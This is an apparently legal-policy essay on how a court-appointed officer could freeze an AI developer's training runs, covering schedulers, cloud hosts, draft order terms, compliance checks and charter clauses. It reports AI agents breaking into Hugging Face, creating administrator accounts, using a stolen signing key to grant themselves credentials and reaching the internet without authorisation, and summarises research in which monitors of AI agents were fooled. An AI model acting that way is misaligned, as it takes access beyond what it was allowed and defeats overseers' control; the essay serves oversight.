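With the hosts' help, a court officer could probably stop most of a large developer's training within a day or two, but would need weeks to find the rest. OpenAI's experience in July 2026 supports this. The company had to shut down a family of its models after some of them, running as agents in a security test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had full access to its machines and wanted the shutdown to work, yet ten days after the first alert it found a version still running.

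### How a training run starts, stops and resumes

An engineer starts a training run by submitting a job to a scheduler, a program that allocates the chips. The job specifies the code, the data and the number of chips. When enough chips are free, the scheduler reserves them and runs the code on all of them. The chips work on different parts of the calculation and constantly exchange results. The training program periodically saves checkpoints, which hold the weights and everything else it needs to resume.

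Hardware failures frequently interrupt large training runs, and one faulty chip can stop the whole job. *MoFa* (2025), a paper on modelling the performance of such runs, cites Meta's training of a Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, which had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Developers have therefore automated recovery. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a 504-chip cluster whose software monitors temperature, power, network traffic and training progress. When something fails, the software removes the faulty machine, finds a replacement and restarts the job from its last checkpoint.

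Automatic restarts make it harder for an officer to stop a job. If he only kills the job, the scheduler may treat that as another failure and start it again. He has to cancel it in the scheduler, switch off automatic restarts and block anyone from resubmitting it. If the halt still allows smaller runs, he also has to check restarts closely, because a forbidden one could look like a routine recovery.

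### Where the machines are

Who can turn a machine off depends on who runs the building. At a site rented from a cloud company, the developer starts and stops jobs through an account, but the cloud company controls the hardware and can suspend the account. Outside partners will manage the data centres Anthropic plans to lease, so a court-appointed officer could ask them to cut the network or the power. At a site the developer runs itself, the officer would need his own people in the building.

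Anthropic mostly rents its compute, and its suppliers include more than the three big cloud companies and SpaceX. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists the smaller cloud firms Nscale and Lambda, whose contracts are together worth up to $86 billion. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, report that Anthropic also spent $5.0 billion in one quarter on short-term compute, which it buys when demand exceeds its long-term capacity. An officer's list of sites could therefore be out of date within weeks.

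The company can also move to unfamiliar machines quickly. In a video for investors that the programmer Simon Willison excerpted, co-founder Tom Brown says that Anthropic trains and runs Claude on four families of chips. Adding a new family used to take dozens of engineers months. This year, one of the company's models got Claude running on AMD's chips in three days with almost no human help. An order should cover every machine the company uses, because a list of addresses or chip types would leave gaps.

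Anthropic has built what it calls an orchestration layer, software that decides which work runs on which chips at which cloud provider, Forlini reports. A rule added there could block forbidden jobs at several providers at once. However, an engineer with a direct login to one of the clouds might be able to start a job without going through the layer.

### What the officer has to control

| Control point | What it lets the officer do | How someone could get around it |
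|---|---|---|
| Administrator accounts | Decide who can log in and what they can change | Use a spare account or a password stored in a program |
| Schedulers and the orchestration layer | Cancel jobs and block new ones | Start a job directly on a machine |
| Cloud accounts and contracts | Cut off whole sites through their hosts | Open an account through a subsidiary or a friendly company |
| Stored weights | Prevent anyone from resuming a run or training a model further | Use a copy made before he arrived |
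| Staff | Operate all of the above | Work slowly, or mislabel a job |

Changing employees' passwords would not be enough to control the accounts, because programs have accounts too. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders to the Hugging Face incident removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. Agents in a separate test had recovered a stolen signing key and used it to issue themselves new administrator credentials. An officer would have to replace both the credentials and the keys that the systems use to issue them.

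AI agents could also undermine a freeze without anyone ordering them to. An agent assigned to keep a training run going might resubmit a cancelled job, and the executives could still truthfully tell the judge that nobody had disobeyed her. So the officer has to find and stop the agents that manage jobs before he stops the jobs.

### From the first hour to the first month

Suppose the Court of Chancery appoints a receiver under section 322 because a developer has restarted a forbidden run. He has to do some of his work before the company hears about the appointment. If the court gives him the power to appoint agents described in section 291 of the Delaware Code, *Receivers for insolvent corporations; appointment and powers*, he can bring technical deputies. He would want people who have run large clusters on each kind of chip the developer uses, and at least one security specialist. Engineers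 from rival developers have the right experience but also a conflict of interest. People from national laboratories, which run their own supercomputers, would be safer but would take longer to learn the developer's software.

In the first hour, the court's appointee serves the order on the company and all its known hosts simultaneously, so that nobody has time to copy the weights. The hosts give the appointee's deputies administrator access, stop everyone else from creating accounts or deleting data, and suspend the logins of anyone the judge has named.

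On the first day, the officer stops the training runs. Normally he should save a final checkpoint first, so that the company can resume where it left off if the judge or an appeal court later cancels the order. This reduces the loss the company can claim, and the checkpoint is also evidence of what it was training. But anyone who wanted to secretly resume the run would need this file. If the officer doesn't trust the people who would save it, he can stop the run at once and keep the last automatic checkpoint. That would probably lose a few hours' work at most, since training runs fail often and so have to save frequently.

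Over the first week he seals the weights and looks for copies. OpenAI moved the affected models' checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. The company's dates show how slippery the word "stopped" can be:

- **19 July:** A security alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the test that had gone wrong.
- **20 July:** It begins blocking that test from running at all.
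- **23 July:** Staff report that they have shut down all work involving the family of models and locked its weights.
- **25 July:** OpenAI stops all training and inference related to the main model, and to models derived from it.
- **29 July:** It shuts down another, little-used checkpoint from the same family.

The 23 July report seems to have been premature, although nobody had an obvious reason to mislead the company. An officer who is told on the fourth day that everything has stopped should assume that something is still running.

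For the rest of the month, the court officer would spend most of his time on permitted work that the freeze had interrupted. After the incident, OpenAI paused inference in its research clusters for any run of its leading models that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the jobs individually to decide which could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published 30 days after the first alert, says that a significant number of jobs involving its next model, Astra, were still paused. A court officer would have to do the same review, with the developer's lawyers arguing about each job.

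For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks) on its latest models intended for release. Fortune (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. The episode shows that a large developer can pause an important kind of training and stay in business. But the pause was voluntary and very short, and OpenAI could have ended it at any time.

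The officer might arrive to find no ready way to halt the developer's runs. In August OpenAI was still developing tools to identify and halt tests across the company, and clarifying who could stop a run or approve a restart. Other developers may be less prepared. ZURB describes how Guidelight AI Standards graded five companies on their published plans to contain a model. OpenAI scored highest, with three points out of five, and Meta showed no evidence of any plan. Companies may keep better plans private, partly because a lawyer would warn them that breaking a public promise could count as deceptive marketing. A judge could order a developer to hand over its private plan on the first day.

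### Draft terms for the order

An order to halt large training runs, with inference still allowed, could say roughly this:

1. The company must stop every job that changes a model's weights and uses more than a stated amount of computation. Jobs that build on one another count as one.
2. The ban covers released models, unreleased models and anything derived from them, on any machine that the company or its subsidiaries use.
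3. The officer controls the administrator accounts, schedulers and cloud accounts, and may give his deputies the same access.
4. Every host that receives the order must follow his instructions about the company's machines and send him usage records directly.
5. The company must save and seal the weights from stopped runs within 24 hours. Nobody may copy, move, use or unseal them without written approval from the officer and a second person whom the judge has named.
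6. Inference for customers, security work and safety tests may continue within stated limits.
7. Two named executives must give the officer a complete list of running jobs every week and certify that it is accurate.
8. The company may not punish an employee for giving the officer information or refusing to work on a forbidden job.
9. If anyone disputes whether a job is forbidden, it stays off until the officer decides, which he must do within 48 hours. Either side can then ask the judge to review his decision.
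10. The halt ends on a stated date, or when a named laboratory certifies that the model has passed its test. Only the judge can end it sooner.

The second term mentions unreleased models because developers train many that the public never sees. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2 but used it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. An order that listed only the company's products would not cover Model 2.

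The fourth term is the most legally vulnerable, because the hosts are not parties to the lawsuit. A court can usually bind non-parties who know about an order and help someone break it. Requiring Google to hand over usage records every week goes further, and might need a subpoena or the developer's written consent. The officer could give that consent if the order let him exercise the developer's rights under its cloud contracts.

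The ninth term would cause the most arguments. If disputed jobs kept running until the officer ruled on them, a developer could finish many short ones by disputing everything. Keeping them off means a cautious officer can delay harmless work for two days at a time, but that delay is easier to undo than a completed job.

### Checking compliance

An officer could compare records from three sources. The developer's schedulers record what each job was and how many chips it used. The cloud companies measure how much computing each account consumed. The data centres, or their electricity suppliers, have records of how much power each site drew. The developer could falsify its own job records, but it would need the other companies' help to make their records match.

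Suppose, using invented numbers, that the hosts report a developer used 10 million chip-hours in a week, but its job records account for only 9.6 million. The missing 400,000 chip-hours equal about 2,400 chips running all week, enough for a serious experiment. The officer would ask for an explanation and have his deputies inspect those machines.

A custodian or receiver should use the hosts' measurements rather than their bills. With minimum payments like Anthropic's, a bill might not fall during a freeze, or rise if someone broke the freeze. As Forlini notes, Anthropic warns in its filing of the business risk that suppliers may learn about its compute needs and use this knowledge to compete with it. The same knowledge would be very useful to a court.

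Power readings are a good way to check a freeze if everything is supposed to be off. The 16,384 chips in Meta's run were Nvidia H100s, each rated at up to 700 watts, so together they could draw about 11 megawatts before cooling. That draw would be hard to explain during a total freeze. But if inference continues, the chips may be almost as busy as before, and it would be hard to tell from power readings what the chips are doing.

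Other patterns help distinguish inference from training. Inference for customers tends to rise and fall with the working day, while a training run is steadier and regularly writes large new files of weights to storage. The officer's deputies should therefore watch storage closely, and could treat any new model-sized file as a breach until somebody explained it.

The developer's own monitoring would help a court officer less than one might hope, because the officer would inherit any gaps in it. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how one of the evaluation group's researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that watches its AI agents. Posing as a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but would have been caught almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. The result is therefore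 more reassuring about AI models, whose reasoning a company can often read, than about engineers, who can plan in their heads. In October 2026 METR also reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, some of which OpenAI has since closed.

### Hard cases

Some work, such as further training of a released model, would be hard to classify even if everyone cooperated. If customers can trick a model into helping with a cyberattack, a small amount of training might fix the flaw, but a strict ban would leave it in place. However, a small amount of training can also make a model much more capable or more dangerous. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI already sold, but OpenAI had trained it to be more persistent and better at teamwork. The officer could approve safety fixes individually, cap the total computation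 spent on each model since the order began, and require tests before and after each fix.

Reinforcement learning is hard to classify because much of the work is inference, in which the model makes its attempts, and only the last step changes the weights. An order that bans only the last step would be easy to check, because the officer would look for new weights. But the developer could still generate, score and store millions of attempts during the halt, then train on them the day the order lapsed. To prevent that, the order has to forbid collecting scored attempts for later training. This would be harder to check, because companies also score a model's answers for ordinary safety tests. Limiting how many scored answers they may keep, and for how long, would be a workable compromise.

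Experiments below an order's compute threshold may be the largest loophole. Brown told investors that Anthropic keeps discovering what it calls compute multipliers, improvements that let it train an equally good model with less computing. With a fourfold multiplier, a model that used to need 100 units of compute needs 25. A second fourfold multiplier would reduce that to about 6, because the gains compound. If an order banned runs above 50 units, a developer could use small, permitted experiments to find one fourfold improvement and then lawfully train the model the order was meant to prevent.

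A judge could respond by capping the total compute for experiments each month and lowering the threshold as methods improve. An expert would have to estimate how much methods had improved, and the people who know this best work for the developer. A tight cap would also hurt safety research, which uses small experiments too. OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority when it moved jobs back into service after its incident, and an officer could do the same within the cap.

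Finally, other companies may have copies of the weights. Anthropic runs Claude on machines that belong to its suppliers, so those machines must hold copies while they serve customers. An injunction would bar a supplier from knowingly training a copy on the developer's behalf. It probably wouldn't cover a partner that held a copy under its own licence and trained it for its own purposes. The officer could enforce the licence's limits and refuse to send new versions. He should ask for a list of every outside copy in the first week, before anyone has a reason to leave one out.

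### Freezing everything, freezing training or running the company

| | Freeze everything | Freeze training only | Run the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task | Keep the machines off | Tell forbidden jobs from permitted ones | Decide what the company should do |
| People he needs | Hosts, guards and a few technicians | Deputies and many of the developer's engineers | Nearly everyone |
| Best check | Power use | New weights in storage, and usage records | None that is simple |
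| Likeliest failure | Customers and staff persuade the judge to lift it | Someone disguises training as permitted work | He follows the executives' advice because he cannot judge it |

A total freeze is the easiest to impose and check, but it would stop much more than the developer's products. Claude writes about 90% of its own code, according to the French trade publication LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), an account of Anthropic's October filing. Willison quotes company figures showing that code changes rose from around 2,500 a day in May 2026 to over 30,000 a day in September. Claude is by far the heaviest user of the system that stores these changes. Engineers on one Anthropic team say that Claude has checked and corrected most changes at least once before a person looks at them.

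If the officer turned off Claude, the engineers could still write code by hand, but they would produce only a small fraction as much. A short freeze might be tolerable. Anthropic's chart of daily code changes includes a "quiet week" at the end of July, when the number fell from several thousand a day to below 1,000 with no obvious harm to the company. In a long freeze, employees would have to maintain, without Claude, an enormous body of code that Claude had mostly written.

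Security is a more urgent problem. OpenAI uses automated investigators to examine suspicious behaviour by its models, and uses its models to look for weaknesses in its systems. It expects models to do most security work soon. A total freeze would remove part of the need for this work, because no internal agents would be running. But outside attackers would still have their own AI tools, and sealed weights worth billions of dollars would be an attractive target. A judge could allow a fixed amount of inference for security, using a model the company had already released. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, so a modest exception would probably be enough.

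Freezing only training avoids most of these problems and lets the company keep earning money. But the officer has to police the hard cases for as long as the halt lasts, and rivals keep their access to the model. Some developers train their own models on the answers of better ones, which is called distillation. Anthropic told investors that distillation accounted for 5% to 7% of its revenue before it clamped down. A company whose training is frozen could therefore, against its wishes, help its competitors catch up.

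Running the company is the hardest option, because the officer has to decide what research is worth doing and which risks are acceptable. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until smaller runs had produced more evidence that the model would behave as intended. The company's own experts could reasonably disagree about how much evidence is enough. A lawyer or accountant in charge would have to rely on someone else's judgment, and the people best placed to advise would mostly be those who wanted to go ahead with the run.

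He would also have to make these decisions quickly. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026 partly because its models had for a time compared poorly with its rivals' in practical quality. An officer who delayed a training run might therefore lose the company customers within months. From January 2027 he would have to decide whether to cancel the first of its large contracts with SpaceX, which would be hard to do without a view on how much training the company should do over the next few years. A halt requires none of these decisions if the order specifies what is forbidden, so an applicant should ask for control over the computers and leave the rest of the business to its managers.

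### Whether the staff would help

A few willing engineers could operate a freeze, and the court-appointed officer needs their help more than he needs the freeze to be popular. He also has to limit what everyone else can do, because any one of them might undo the freeze.

Many employees would have reasons to resist a halt. They own shares that would probably lose value, and they joined the company to build better models. Those who resigned could join a competitor and take with them any ideas for compute multipliers they remembered. California law would make it hard to stop them from joining, although they would still have to keep the company's trade secrets. If enough of them left, the halt could shift research to a developer that no court was supervising.

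Other employees might welcome an officer. Fortune (2026) reported in September that a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic said concern rose with seniority and that researchers had no reliable way to make AI systems behave as intended. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quoted an unnamed source on real concern among researchers inside the companies. In November Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely.

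Some of these people may not support a halt. Someone can oppose releasing a model and still want to train it further, perhaps because they think more training will fix it. The former Anthropic researcher explained that companies keep building partly because they fear less responsible competitors. A court order against one developer doesn't restrain its competitors, so it could make that fear worse. Some employees who would support an industry-wide pause would probably oppose a halt at their own company alone.

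A court order may win over some of the undecided. An engineer who refuses on his own initiative to start a training run risks his job. If a judge has forbidden the run, he is obeying the law by refusing and might go to jail if he knowingly starts it. Most engineers in that position would probably comply even if they thought the judge was wrong.

The officer can make compliance more attractive to staff. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company moved staff to security, safety and alignment work during its pause. An officer enforcing a halt could encourage the same move, so that researchers had useful work while their runs were off. He could also ask the judge to let the company pay bonuses to the engineers who operate the freeze, since rivals would try to hire them.

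A court-appointed officer should talk to junior staff as well as executives. In late May 2026, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and getting internet access it was not supposed to have. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know about the board, and the break-in at Hugging Face began a few days later. An officer who hears only from the general counsel and the chief executive could miss a forbidden training run in the same way, even if neither lies.

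## Naming the officer in advance, and lighter forms of supervision

A developer could settle many of these questions in its charter and contracts before any dispute begins, including what triggers a halt, which officer would enforce it, which systems the officer would control and who would pay the officer. Delaware law allows most of these terms, but a company cannot give the Court of Chancery new powers or force a judge to use existing ones.

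### A clause that names the trigger and the candidate

Section 102(b)(1) of the DGCL lets a charter include almost any rule about running the company that does not conflict with Delaware law. A charter could therefore record the stockholders' agreement that a particular person should take control of the training computers if a named laboratory reports a failed test and training has not stopped within 48 hours.

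The clause would not appoint him, because a failed test is not a ground for appointing a custodian under section 226, and the parties probably cannot make it one. In *El Paso Natural Gas v. TransAmerican* (1995), the Delaware Supreme Court held that two companies could not bring a dispute within the Court of Chancery's limited jurisdiction just by agreeing to sue there. A stockholder could still ask the Court of Chancery for an injunction to enforce the clause, because it regularly hears such requests.

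A clause can even make a custodian harder to get. Stuhlmiller writes that applicants in deadlock cases generally must show that the deadlock has lasted a significant time and that nothing less drastic would end it. If the charter has its own method for breaking ties, a judge would want to see it fail first. The statute requires this for close corporations (private companies with few stockholders that have chosen a special legal status) when the stockholders manage the company themselves. Under section 352, reproduced in FindLaw's *Appointment of custodian for close corporation*, if those stockholders are deadlocked, the court can appoint a custodian only after any agreed remedy has failed.

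The clause would still be worth having. It would replace an argument about whether the model is dangerous with a simpler one about whether the laboratory reported a failure. It could also state that a breach causes irreparable harm, and Delaware judges often accept such a statement in a contract unless the facts plainly contradict it. The candidate could prepare by learning the developer's systems and recruiting deputies, which might save more time than any contract wording.

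A judge does not have to accept the candidate, though. Thomas Braziel, the receiver who took Fund.com's money, was the applicant's own nominee. A candidate whom the developer chose and paid for years could instead be too close to the executives. The clause should probably list several people, chosen by someone other than the executives, and leave the final choice to the judge.

### Consent to a receiver

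American mortgage lenders often require borrowers to agree in advance to a receiver if they default. Judges usually give that consent a lot of weight but still decide for themselves whether to appoint one. A developer could make the same promise to an investor or a safety organisation. Since 2024, section 122(18) of Delaware's corporation law has expressly allowed a corporation to contract with its stockholders not to do certain things, or to do them only with someone's approval.

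Consent would help an applicant with the least-power rule. A developer that had agreed in writing that fines would not be an adequate remedy would struggle to persuade the judge to try them first, although she could still insist on doing so.

A court order agreed in advance would be much stronger than a private promise. If a developer broke a private promise, someone would have to sue and win a court order, and the developer would have to break that order too before section 322 applied. If the developer had instead settled a Delaware lawsuit and the judge had turned the settlement into an order, the first breach would be enough. The order could already name the officer and list his powers. The lawsuit would have to involve a genuine dispute, because a judge would be suspicious of a friendly plaintiff who sued only to get the order. California law lets a judge appoint a receiver to carry out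 a judgment.

A developer might instead adopt a clause in which its owners give up the right to ask for a court officer. In *R&R Capital v. Buck & Doe Run Valley Farms* (2008), the Court of Chancery enforced a similar clause, in which the members of several LLCs had waived the right to seek dissolution. The LLC statute gives owners unusual freedom to write their own rules, so the same waiver in a corporation's charter is more doubtful. Even a valid waiver would probably not stop a judge from appointing a receiver to enforce her own order.

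### A special stockholder and a director who controls training

A special class of stock would be useful for creating a stockholder who has the information and money to sue. It would not be needed to apply for a custodian, since any stockholder can already do that. The charter could give the class the right to see test results and to enforce the pause clause in court, and a separate vote on any change to either right.

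These rights should be explicit, especially at a public benefit corporation. Under section 367, stockholders can sue over the directors' duty to balance interests only if they hold at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A trust with one special share of little value might not meet that threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI already have special classes of stock that elect directors, so either could add a right to enforce a pause to its existing class.

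The charter can also take the decision away from the majority of the board. Section 141(a) allows a charter to give some of the board's powers to someone else, and section 141(d) allows it to give one director more votes than the others. A developer's charter could bar any run above a stated scale from starting or continuing without the approval of a director elected by the special class. Under section 141(k), only that class could remove the director without cause.

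This looks like the best of the available tools, because that director could stop a run without going to court. If the executives ignored the decision, a judge would only have to find out whether the director had approved the run. The developer could also set up its schedulers to reject any large job that lacks the director's digital signature. An engineer with administrator access might get around that, so the director would still need outside help against determined insiders. Relying on one person is also risky, because that person could fall ill, give in to pressure or be wrong.

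It would be simpler to give the cautious directors a veto than to give them enough extra votes after a failed test to tie the board. A tie would create a ground for appointing a custodian, but the custodian might vote to train, and a judge might think the deadlock was manufactured.

### Paying the officer in advance

TransPerfect paid Robert Pincus late and sued him over his bills. A developer could avoid such a dispute by putting money into an irrevocable trust at an outside bank, which would pay the officer when the judge approved his invoices.

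If the officer needed 50 engineers and security specialists at $1 million a year each, and spent the same total amount on lawyers, the cost would be $100 million a year. That is about half a day of the compute payments Anthropic owes in the first year of its commitments. The developer should fund the trust while its own finances are healthy. If it later went bankrupt, its creditors' representative could usually challenge a transfer made in the previous two years if the company was insolvent at the time and received too little in return. The candidate's retainer should be the same whether or not a halt occurs, so that he has no financial reason to find a breach.

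An agreement with the cloud companies might be more valuable than the money. When a business borrows against its bank account, the lender and the bank often sign a control agreement that requires the bank to follow the lender's instructions about the account. A developer and its cloud companies could sign a similar agreement that requires the cloud companies to suspend training and hand over usage records when the officer shows them a court order. The cloud companies would then have accepted duties that a judge might struggle to impose on companies outside the lawsuit. No AI developer is known to have signed such an agreement.

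### How a later majority could undo the arrangement

Amending the charter is the most direct way to remove a pause clause. Under section 242, this normally takes the board's approval and a majority of the outstanding voting stock. The special class gets its own vote if the amendment would harm its special rights, and a clause that requires a supermajority can be changed only by the same supermajority.

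The developer could get around the class vote by merging into a subsidiary whose charter had no pause clause, which would eliminate the special stock. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), preferred stockholders got a vote on such a merger only because their charter protected them against changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". Leaving those words out of the developer's charter could defeat the whole arrangement.

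Leaving Delaware has also become easier. Until August 2022, section 266 required every stockholder's approval for a company to convert into another state's corporation, but a majority of the outstanding voting stock is now enough. In *Maffei v. Palkon* (2025), the Delaware Supreme Court applied a lenient standard to TripAdvisor's decision to move to Nevada, partly because the stockholders who objected had not identified a particular claim that the move would impair. A developer that left a week after failing a safety test would have a harder time getting the same standard.

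The special class should therefore have a veto over amendments, mergers, moves to another state and sales of the main assets. The same veto would protect the director's authority over training. The pause should also cover subsidiaries, because otherwise the company could train models through one.

Contracts survive a merger or a move better than charter terms do. A trust fund, an agreement with a host or a consent to a receiver would normally remain in force, because the company keeps its old obligations. But once the company had left Delaware, a section 322 receiver could reach only the company's assets there, so the contract should also forbid the move. None of this helps if the holder of the special stock agrees to the change.

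### Officers with less power

A judge who refuses to appoint a receiver may accept someone with a smaller job.

| Officer | What he does | Power over the computers | Main weakness for a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Inspects the company and reports | None | Someone else has to act on the report |
| Special master | Investigates, settles details or runs a process for the judge | Only what the order gives him | The judge usually has to review his work |
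| Provisional director | Votes on a deadlocked board | Only through the board | Available only at close corporations |
| Substitute for a specific act | Does one thing that the company refused to do | Enough to do that thing | The company can undo it the next day |

A monitor is the easiest to obtain, since he leaves the managers in charge. The technical committee in the Google search case is a monitor made up of experts. In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, of the federal court in Washington, found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. His 2025 remedies last six years and require Google to share some of its search data with competitors. The committee helps the government plaintiffs implement and enforce the remedies. Its members must have expertise in fields such as software engineering, artificial intelligence and data security, and cannot have worked for Google or a competitor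 in the previous six months.

That short waiting period is a sensible model for AI, where a lifetime ban would exclude nearly everyone who has run a large training cluster. But the committee advises and does not operate Google's computers. A similar committee at an AI developer could detect a forbidden run quickly but would have to wait for a judge to act. Google also appealed the remedies in January 2026, and the government cross-appealed in February.

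A special master can do more, and *Crystallex v. Venezuela* shows how long the appointment can last. Crystallex, a Canadian mining company, won about $1.2 billion plus interest from Venezuela in 2016 for taking over its gold project. To collect, it sought the shares of a Delaware company that belongs to Venezuela's state oil company and owns the oil refiner Citgo. In April 2021 the federal court in Delaware appointed Robert Pincus as special master to organise a sale of the shares. He was discharged as TransPerfect's custodian the same month.

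Judge Leonard Stark approved a sale to Amber Energy, an affiliate of the investment firm Elliott, in November 2025, more than four and a half years later. The sale still needed a licence from the US Treasury, and the losing side appealed. Citgo's own managers kept running the refineries, so the case provides little evidence about whether a special master could have shut one down. At an AI developer, a special master would be most useful for deciding disputes about which jobs are forbidden, while a receiver or the hosts kept those jobs from running.

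A provisional director under section 353 must be impartial and cannot be a stockholder or creditor. He votes like any other director, and the court can appoint him whatever the charter says, so here the parties plainly cannot limit its power. Section 352 also lets the court appoint him instead of a custodian. Both sections apply only to close corporations, which can have no more than 30 stockholders of record and cannot have made a public offering. This rules out Anthropic. He would also be no help against a united board, which could outvote him.

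The Court of Chancery's Rule 70 provides the smallest intervention. If a judgment orders a company to perform a specific act and the company fails to do it in time, the judge can have someone else do it at the company's expense, and the act counts as the company's own. A technician could cancel a job, revoke a list of passwords or send a cloud company a notice suspending an account. The rule fits poorly with an order that says only "do not train", because nobody can refrain from training on the company's behalf, which is another reason for the order to name specific jobs and deadlines. Under the least-power rule, a substitute would be a natural first request, and a receiver the next if the company restarted the job.

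### What plaintiffs have asked for

The main lawsuits against AI developers in 2026 seek injunctions and money. No request for a custodian or receiver has been reported in any of them.

Elon Musk came closest to asking for long-term court supervision. According to a brief OpenAI (2026) filed in the federal court in Oakland that April, less than three weeks before the trial, Musk wanted an order holding the company to its original charter commitments, with every future product release, fundraising and corporate transaction subject to the court's contempt power. He also wanted the judge to remove Sam Altman and Greg Brockman from their posts and reverse the 2025 restructuring. OpenAI objected that the court would have to police business decisions "without endpoint or any workable limiting principle", and would displace the two attorneys general who already supervise the nonprofit. A jury rejected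 Musk's suit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

OpenAI's objection to Musk's proposal is a good one, and anyone seeking a halt should expect to hear it again. It would be weaker against an order that set a numerical limit on training, named an officer to check that limit, and had an end date.

The eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October want changes to ChatGPT, penalties and damages, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. That comes close to a halt with a condition for restarting, but Xinhua's article doesn't mention anyone who would check whether OpenAI had met the condition.

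Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that California, in its November suit over the Hugging Face break-in, seeks orders to stop unlawful practices and end a public nuisance, civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, restitution and the surrender of profits. The article lists no request for a monitor, but the phrase "Other Equitable Relief" in the title of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* leaves room to ask for one.

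The allegations make a fairly good case for a monitor. California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. Only 27 of the incidents were public, according to Xinhua. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports a company spokesperson's statement that OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem and had published technical and independent reports. A monitor with direct access to the records could tell the judge which account was right.

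Plaintiffs in two other cases have asked more directly for a halt. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and on 28 September it asked a state court for a temporary injunction against building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026). In November, four nonprofits sued five developers in San Francisco to freeze work on the most advanced models. The defendants are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies, which are mostly beyond the reach of Delaware's court (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026).

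Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November. According to a Reuters report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing and would not resume until it had more safeguards. The timing does not prove that the motion caused the pause. The pause gives OpenAI an argument that no order is necessary, but it leaves the company to decide when its safeguards are good enough.

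### Whether a court could act in time

Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown, thinks courts are too slow to be relied on. In *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* (2026), he points to the *New York Times* copyright suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, which began in 2023 and had more than 1,300 docket entries by May 2026 but was not close to a decision. In the first three months of 2026, while the parties argued over logs and a deposition, Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $9 billion to nearly $20 billion. He argues that this kind of growth influences the result, because judges hesitate to rule against an industry on which so much money depends.

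Florida's case against OpenAI shows how a few months can pass without a decision on an injunction. The first question was which court would hear the case. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reported on 10 September that a federal judge had returned it to state court. The request for an injunction came 18 days later and was still undecided after six weeks.

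Courts can move much faster. Wilf-Townsend notes that Anthropic quickly won a preliminary injunction against the Defense Department and judges have ways to speed up even complicated cases. He also recommends that lawmakers write bright-line rules and use competent outside auditors. A developer could adopt both in its own charter without waiting for a legislature.

Terms agreed in advance would remove several of the usual delays, because the parties would already know which court to use, who may sue, which laboratory's report counts, who the candidates are and what the officer may control. Such terms would also help with the money problem, since investors who bought shares with a pause clause in the charter could hardly claim that a pause surprised them. With an agreed court order as well, the time from a breach to an appointment might fall from several months to a week or two.

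That estimate assumes the developer would dispute only the facts. It would probably also argue that the clause was invalid, since no Delaware court is known to have enforced one like it, and an appeal on that point could outlast the training run. Section 111 allows the Court of Chancery to rule on the validity of a charter provision, so a developer that wanted its promise to be believed could invite a stockholder who really disagreed with the clause to challenge it before any model had failed a test.
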